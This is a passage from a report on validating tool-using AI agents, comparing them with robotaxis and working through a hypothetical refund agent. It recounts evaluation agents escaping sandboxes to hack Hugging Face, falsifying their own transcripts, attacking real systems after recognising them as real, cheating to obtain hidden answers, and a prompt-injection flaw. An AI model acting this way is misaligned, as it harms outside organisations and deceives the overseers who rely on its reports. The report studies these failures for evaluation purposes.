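| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the break-in |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible.

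OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other as well as from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Each agent had its own sandbox, but all used the same service to install software. Testing a single agent could not have exposed that problem, just as testing a single robotaxi could not have exposed the queue for remote assistance in the San Francisco blackout.

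Faulty tasks gave the agents a reason to look for a way around them. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. Those 198 were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the ones agents discussed with each other. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. They were trying to bypass a check that OpenAI's version of the program didn't include, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

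The repairs in early July closed the routes that OpenAI had found, but the agents found another within days. Waymo's freeway repairs had the same weakness. By then, OpenAI had had six weeks of warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response, but says this is clearer in hindsight and that the people leading the response in July did not know what the messages meant. That explanation is plausible, but better sandboxes won't fix the problem of teams not passing on such signs.

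### A sealed test that was open all along

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and it found six in which its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access. The connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment.

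| Model | Consequence | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's live data | Carried on in all four runs |
| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped |

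The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, and Anthropic found all three in late July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about their environment. This is a fair defence of much of what happened, since hacking exercises contain realistic targets. It is weaker for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 identified the system as real in its written reasoning and continued the attack. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its environment. The newest of the three models behaved best, but each model faced a different scenario, so the results can't establish a trend.

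The simpler lesson for validation is to check the barrier, which nobody had done. Someone could have tried to reach the internet from inside the environment before the first run, and Anthropic says that careful checks of this kind would have helped. Actions that everyone treated as simulated had real victims, whereas engineers who test cars in simulation worry about the opposite problem, that the simulated street isn't real enough.

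### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

The closest published figure to a measured failure rate comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

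Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. For a count this small, the Wilson formula gives a suitable interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. The models also differ greatly, which the average does not show.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
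|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The formula assumes independent runs, but these runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single connected effort. If the 122 runs held only as much information as 40 independent ones (40 is an illustrative figure, not an estimate), the overall interval would widen to 3–21%.

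Even a precise figure would not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by the intended route, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

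Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while AISI's is one in 12. The roughly 2,000-fold difference is not a measure of relative safety, because the rates depend heavily on which runs are included. Anthropic's total covers many kinds of evaluation. A more relevant total would include only runs in which the connection was open and the agent was struggling to reach its target, but Anthropic has not published that number. The two reviews may also have counted different things, since Anthropic was looking for break-ins and AISI also counted failed attempts.

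Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed further incidents on the same day as AISI.

### How this record compares with the one for robotaxis

| | Robotaxis in the United States | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Miles, which Waymo publishes | No common unit: sessions, runs or tasks |
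| Who notices a failure | Usually someone at the scene | Sometimes nobody for months |
| How cases become public | Reports that NHTSA requires, and press coverage | Mostly disclosures by developers, testers and users |
| Who investigates | Public agencies with legal powers, and the company | The developer, and outsiders whom it invites |
| Main evidence | Vehicle logs and video | Transcripts, some of which agents altered |

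Unlike a mile, a session has no fixed length. It might be one question or a day's work, and a single run can last for millions of words. Developers would also need to say how much access the agent had, because a thousand sessions that can only read files offer far less opportunity for harm than a thousand with control of a live database.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a California law requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Both laws target severe harm or danger, so a loss like Lemkin's would probably not qualify. Neither requires the authorities to publish individual reports, whereas NHTSA publishes them for crashes.

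Outside investigators also depend heavily on the developer. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident for METR over six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. It gave them more than a thousand full transcripts and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment. It acknowledges that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

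The transcripts were also so long that METR used AI agents to analyse them, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected them. The investigators in Tempe had no reason to suspect that the car had edited its log, but in about 7% of these transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified the record of some of their own actions. Every case METR found was small and easy to spot.

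According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent investigations to look for the causes in a model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove them. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

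## How can an agent that acts through tools be validated?

Every step in validating a car has a counterpart for a software agent. Rules about the order of actions transfer well, but estimates of how often the system fails are harder to transfer because people can attack an agent through its inputs and each new model may behave differently.

An agent for a hypothetical shop answers customers and issues refunds, using the shop's database. It has four tools, for finding a customer, reading an order, sending a refund and passing a case to a member of staff. The shop's figures are also hypothetical.

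### The domain and three hazards

The refund agent's operating domain lists requests and permissions, much as a car's lists roads and weather. For example, the shop might limit the agent to refunds of up to $200 on orders from the last 60 days. The payment system can reject a $201 refund whatever the agent decides, whereas a car has to detect for itself that snow is falling. A limit enforced this way is much stronger than a written instruction, such as the code freeze that Replit's agent ignored. Some limits still depend on the agent's judgement. For instance, an instruction to hand over any legal dispute works only if the agent recognises the dispute as a legal one.

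Hazard analysis also applies to agents that act through tools. Analysts ask what happens if an agent sends a refund to the wrong place, twice or too early.

| Hazard | How it could happen | Condition a test can check |
|---|---|---|
| The money goes to the wrong account | A customer who paid by card asks for a refund to another account | The refund goes to the original payment method or the customer's own gift card |
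| The shop pays twice | The payment goes through, but the tool reports a timeout and the agent tries again | Refunds for an order never exceed its price |
| A stranger gets the money or sees the order | The agent acts before checking who is asking | A successful identity check comes first |

Listing every hazard is harder for an agent than for a car. Driving software can only steer, brake and accelerate, but an agent with a general command line can compose commands that nobody has thought of. Giving the refund agent four narrow tools keeps its possible actions few enough to analyse. The agent could still write something harmful, such as a promise of money that the shop doesn't owe.

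### A rule over time

Temporal logic suits agents because the harm often lies in the order of the actions. Let $r$ mean that the agent sends a refund for an order, and $c$ that it has confirmed the customer's identity as the owner of that order. The rule "no refund before the identity check" is then

$$(\neg r\ \mathcal{U}\ c)\ \lor\ \Box\,\neg r.$$

The first part means that no refund happens until the check succeeds. "Until" also requires the check to succeed eventually, so the second part allows for a customer who leaves without identifying themselves and gets no refund.

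A runtime monitor can apply such a rule before each action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor called Agent-C. When the language model proposes a tool call, Agent-C checks whether adding it to the record of earlier calls would break any rule. If it would, the model has to propose something else. The rules can also query the database, so the agent can't satisfy them just by stating that a customer owns an order.

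The researchers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. One simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal and threatened to complain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the shop's policy in its instructions but still tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

| Model | Followed the rules, without and with Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
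|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, 100% | 71.8%, 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, 100% | 66.1%, 70.6% |

The 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C blocks any call that breaks a rule. It shows that the agent obeyed the formulas, which may not match the policy exactly. The policy in this example allows refunds to "an existing gift card", but Kamath and colleagues' formula accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". Unless the refund tool checks who owns the card, an agent could score 100% while paying a fraudster. About a quarter of Sonnet's tasks still ended without a correct result.

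If nobody has written the rules down, testers can infer some of them from successful runs. In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) merge two to ten successful runs into one graph and keep only the states that every path to success in the graph includes. For a refund, opening the order would be essential, but rereading the returns policy would be optional if only some runs included it. A new run passes if it reaches the essential states in the right order and ends in the right state.

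They built such a model from three runs of an agent that operates a code editor, then tested it on 25 others, 14 of which had failed. It classified all 25 correctly, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were 82.2% accurate. With so few runs, the true error rate could be as high as 11%, and most of the failures came from one editor extension that the researchers had deliberately left out. The method was weaker at explaining failures, correctly attributing 8 of 11 product faults and only one of three agent mistakes. It would also be risky to rely on for payments. Because it allows extra steps between the essential ones, a run that sends a second refund could pass.

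### Does the test database behave like the real one?

A company can copy its own database far more exactly than an engineer can copy a street. Other parts of the agent's environment are harder to reproduce, including the outside payment service, the customers, and the staff who edit the same order as the agent.

Testers could look for a simulation gap by replaying the tool calls from 1,000 past conversations on the copy and comparing each response with the recorded one. Suppose 99% of the responses match. In the rest, the real payment service returned "pending" for a few seconds, while the copy returned "paid" at once. This difference matters because an agent that sees "pending" may pay again. The testers would add the delay to the copy, repeat the double-payment test, and confirm the result with small real refunds between the company's own accounts.

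OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a similar check on coding agents. An unreleased model could damage live systems, so OpenAI had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. A separate program then compared simulated sessions with real ones and picked which it judged to be real. At first, it picked the simulated session in 11.6% of comparisons. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model had access to the code repository, past tool responses and read-only connections to live data. Realistic sessions don't guarantee realistic failure rates, so OpenAI also simulated a model that was already in use and found that it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use.

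Most published research on validating such systems relies on simulation. Mirto and colleagues reviewed 262 papers and found that 67% used a simulated environment and 21% a real one. The percentages don't measure how good the research is, and nobody appraised the papers' quality. One person chose which papers to include, and they cover physical systems as well as software agents.

### The same request, eight times

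An agent can handle the same request correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. If it succeeds 90% of the time on every request, the chance that it gets a request right eight times in a row is

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%.$$

Pass^8 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in all of eight runs, while pass@8 counts a task as solved if at least one of the eight succeeds. Pass@8 is useful to a programmer who can test eight drafts and keep the best, but a customer requesting a refund gets only one attempt.

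The average success rate doesn't determine pass^8, because some requests may be harder than others.

| How success varies between requests | Average | All eight runs right |
|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 90% of the time | 90% | 43% |
| Half always succeed, and half succeed 80% of the time | 90% | 58% |
| Nine in ten always succeed, and one in ten never does | 90% | 90% |

The agent in the last row is the easiest to manage because the shop can find out which requests always fail and remove them from the agent's domain. With the agent in the first row, any customer may encounter a failure.

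*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) deals with success rates that differ between tasks. For a task with $C$ successes in $N$ runs, it estimates pass@k as

$$1 - \binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

An agent that succeeds in two of ten runs has a pass@3 score, the estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts, of 53%, but its chance of succeeding in all three is only about 1%. Reporting only pass@k can therefore make a very unreliable agent look acceptable.

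Current models show this gap too. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical tasks, the model GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of one group of 48 tasks right at least once in three attempts, but only 31% right all three times. On another group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents got no task right all three times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out that published scores too often rest on a single run, which can't reveal such differences.

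Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks. They measured the consistency of the results by averaging

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

over the tasks, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. Five successes give 1, but so do five failures, so the measure makes sense only alongside the success rate. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better. Overall reliability, which also covers how well an agent copes with disruptions and judges its own chances of success, improved only slightly over two years of releases.

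The researchers also injected tool faults, such as timeouts, and reworded the instructions. Most models handled the faults well, but many did worse with the reworded instructions. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench for every model, though the newest models broke fewer rules overall. Rabanser and colleagues tested only one agent program per benchmark and used a language model to judge violations, so a shop can't use their results to predict how its own agent will perform. It can still copy the method by running each request several times, with different wording and occasional timeouts.

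### The scoring rule can decide the result

Two testers can watch the same runs and reach very different results. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

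| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far above the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks.

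Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 test requests. It pays 900 correctly, gets 40 wrong, and marks the other 60 "refunded" without sending any money. Its success rate is 90% if the testers count those 60 as failures, 95.7% if they leave them out, and 96% if they accept the database entry as proof. If every request is equally hard, the corresponding chances of eight correct runs in a row are 43%, 71% and 72%.

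For the shop, the 60 cases are plainly failures, and checking the payment service's records would reveal them. Deciding whether to count cheating as failure was harder for METR because it wanted to know what the model can do. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability.

The answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. The same agents were significantly more accurate on the corrected set.

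### Showing that wrongful payments are rare

The shop wants fewer than one wrongful payment in 10,000 refunds. By the zero-failure bound, it needs about 30,000 runs without a wrongful payment to show this with 95% confidence. Software's greatest advantage over cars here is the speed of testing. If each run takes two minutes and 100 run at once, the test takes ten hours. But the runs have to reflect the requests customers actually make. Repeating 50 requests 600 times each would mostly show how the agent handles those 50.

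If the agent makes one wrongful payment in 10,000, measuring that rate to within about 10% takes around a million runs. For a failure rate of one in 100,000, *SCARCE* (2026) estimates that it takes about ten million runs, which the shop's testers would need 139 days to complete.

Directed search can find a wrongful payment much sooner. However, it often has less to guide it than in tests of a car, because an identity check either happened or didn't, and no distance measures how close the agent came to skipping it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also notes that finding a failure doesn't establish how probable it is.

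Importance sampling can give that estimate, and one part of it is easier for language models than for cars, because a language model calculates a probability for every piece of text it produces, while car testers have to guess how likely a pedestrian's next step is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses these probabilities to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. The method draws answers from a second model, which should produce harmful ones more often, and weights them by how likely each answer is under the two models. The estimate still depends on the second model covering every important kind of failure, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns. The probability of each customer request also remains unknown, and a shop that rents its model may not be able to see all the probabilities it needs.

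Developers can replay real requests instead of guessing what customers will ask. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has a new model write a replacement. The resulting forecasts of how often models would misbehave after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For behaviours whose rate changed substantially, the forecasts got the direction of the change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts.

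In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also report where the method did badly. One kind of misbehaviour, in which the model used a browser as a calculator but presented this as a search, was 21 times as common in deployment as they had predicted. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They also found no support for their hypothesis that the forecasts would be more accurate overall than assuming that nothing had changed.

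OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The shop's limit is well above that rate. But the method regenerates only one response at a time, while a wrongful refund may result from a long series of steps.

The acceptable rate of wrongful payments depends on the scale of deployment. At a rate of one per 10,000 refunds, a shop that issues 500 refunds a day would make one wrongful payment every 20 days. At the same rate, thousands of shops that used the same model and together issued five million refunds a day would make 500 wrongful payments a day, and a single fault in the model could affect all the shops at once.

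### Customers who attack, and actions without physical limits

A fraudster can try different messages until one works and then reuse it, whereas rain doesn't adapt to a car's weaknesses. An attacker can also hide instructions in material the agent reads, which researchers call prompt injection. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been patched. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything. For the refund agent, the hidden text could be in a delivery note or a returns form.

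A failure rate measured on ordinary requests therefore says little about fraud. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster, and 20% of those succeed. The rate of wrongful payments is then

$$0.001 \times 0.2 = 2 \text{ in } 10{,}000,$$

which is twice the shop's limit even if the agent never makes a mistake with an honest customer. The share of fraudsters would also grow once word spread that the trick works. Testers can estimate the risk for a stated share of attackers and stated kinds of attack, but they can't treat either number as a constant of nature.

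Physics also limits how quickly a car can get into trouble, which gives a backup controller time to brake. An agent with full access to a database can empty it with one command. The shop has to create its own limits. If the payment system refuses refunds above $200 and allows no more than 15 in any half-hour, and staff can stop the agent within half an hour, the most it can lose before they act is

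$$15 \times \$200 = \$3{,}000.$$

This limit holds whatever the agent or an attacker does, as long as the payment system enforces it and the agent has no other way to send money. It does not protect customers' private data.

### Tests that an agent can recognise

An agent may recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from tests or real use, the model labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replaying real requests therefore removed most of the clues, at least in chat. These figures show that the model can distinguish traditional tests from real use when asked, but not that it behaves differently as a result.

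Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier Anthropic models did, and that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. So far, Anthropic has found that this awareness has only modest effects on the model's behaviour. It reports much the same for Opus 4.8.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed results from experiments on whether thoughts about being tested change a model's behavior. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of models with public parameters. Counting how often a model mentions a test also misses cases where it recognizes the test but doesn't write that down.

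The shop should therefore avoid giving the agent obvious clues that it is being tested, such as a customer called "Test User 14", and compare the agent's behaviour before and after release. The monitor records every refund it blocks, so the shop can make this comparison without waiting for losses. If the agent attempts one forbidden refund per 1,000 requests in tests and three per 1,000 in use, the tests underestimated the rate. The agent might have recognised the tests, or real customers might have been harder to handle.

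### Releasing the agent and undoing its mistakes

A staged release works for an agent much as it does for a fleet of cars, and it is also poor at catching rare faults. If the shop sends 5% of its 500 daily refunds to the agent, the agent will need more than three years to handle 30,000.

The shop can learn faster by letting the agent propose a decision on every request while staff continue to make the payments. It would collect 30,000 decisions in 60 days without the agent putting any money at risk. Staff should record their own decision before they see the agent's. Otherwise they may start to approve its proposals without checking them, much as Uber's operator stopped watching the road. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real use.

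Many of an agent's actions, unlike a collision, can also be reversed. If the shop holds each refund for a day before the money leaves, staff have time to cancel a wrongful one. If their review catches 80% of wrongful refunds, the agent could make one mistake in 2,000 and the shop would still meet its limit of one in 10,000. About 6,000 clean runs would then be enough. The shop would also have to test the review, for instance by planting wrongful refunds. If staff caught all of 14 planted refunds, the shop could be 95% confident that they catch more than 80% of such cases. A delay can't help with the third hazard, because the shop can't reverse the disclosure once a stranger has seen an order.

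Another advantage is that software can record every tool call, response and database change. The tools should write this log themselves, where the agent can't alter it, because agents have sometimes falsified their own records. With such a log, the shop knows exactly how many refunds, identity checks and blocked calls took place. Outsiders lack this kind of exposure data for Waymo's encounters with school buses.

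### What a model update invalidates

When the shop switches to a new model, its existing test results are from an agent it no longer uses. The hazard list, written rules and payment limits remain valid because they don't depend on how the model behaves.

| Evidence | After a model update | After a change to a tool or database |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard list and rules | Keep | Review for new actions |
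| Payment limits and permissions | Keep | Retest |
| Match between test and real database | Check any tools that the new model uses differently | Repeat |
| Consistency over eight runs | Repeat | Repeat |
| 30,000 clean runs | Repeat | Repeat |
| Recognition of tests | Repeat | Repeat if the test data looks different |

An older model's failure rates are a reasonable first guess for a new model's, but the new model still needs testing. When GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. A newer model can also behave worse than its predecessor. In OpenAI's simulated coding sessions, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. An update can also break something that nobody meant to change, as Waymo's August 2025 software release did. The shop can repeat its 30,000 runs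 in ten hours, so it has little reason to guess which results still hold.

Changes to tools are harder to notice, because another company may make them without telling the shop. Suppose the order system starts to write dates with the month first. An order from 3 April now appears as "04/03", which the agent reads as 4 March, and it refuses a refund that the customer is due. Orders misread as more recent than they are could get refunds after the deadline. Rabanser and colleagues tested the models with such changes, including new date formats and renamed fields, and most models handled them well. The researchers caution that their tests cover only some of the changes that agents meet in practice.

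The shop can check for silent changes by running a fixed set of requests every night. A set of 200 has about a 95% chance of exposing a fault that affects 1.5% of requests, if the set is representative. The shop should also include a few requests with dates near the refund deadline, since a random set might contain none.

Researchers have paid little attention to whether a system stays valid over time. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, only 14 were mainly about this question, and a second reviewer put 10 in that category. In 209 of the papers, the system under study did not adapt or receive updates.
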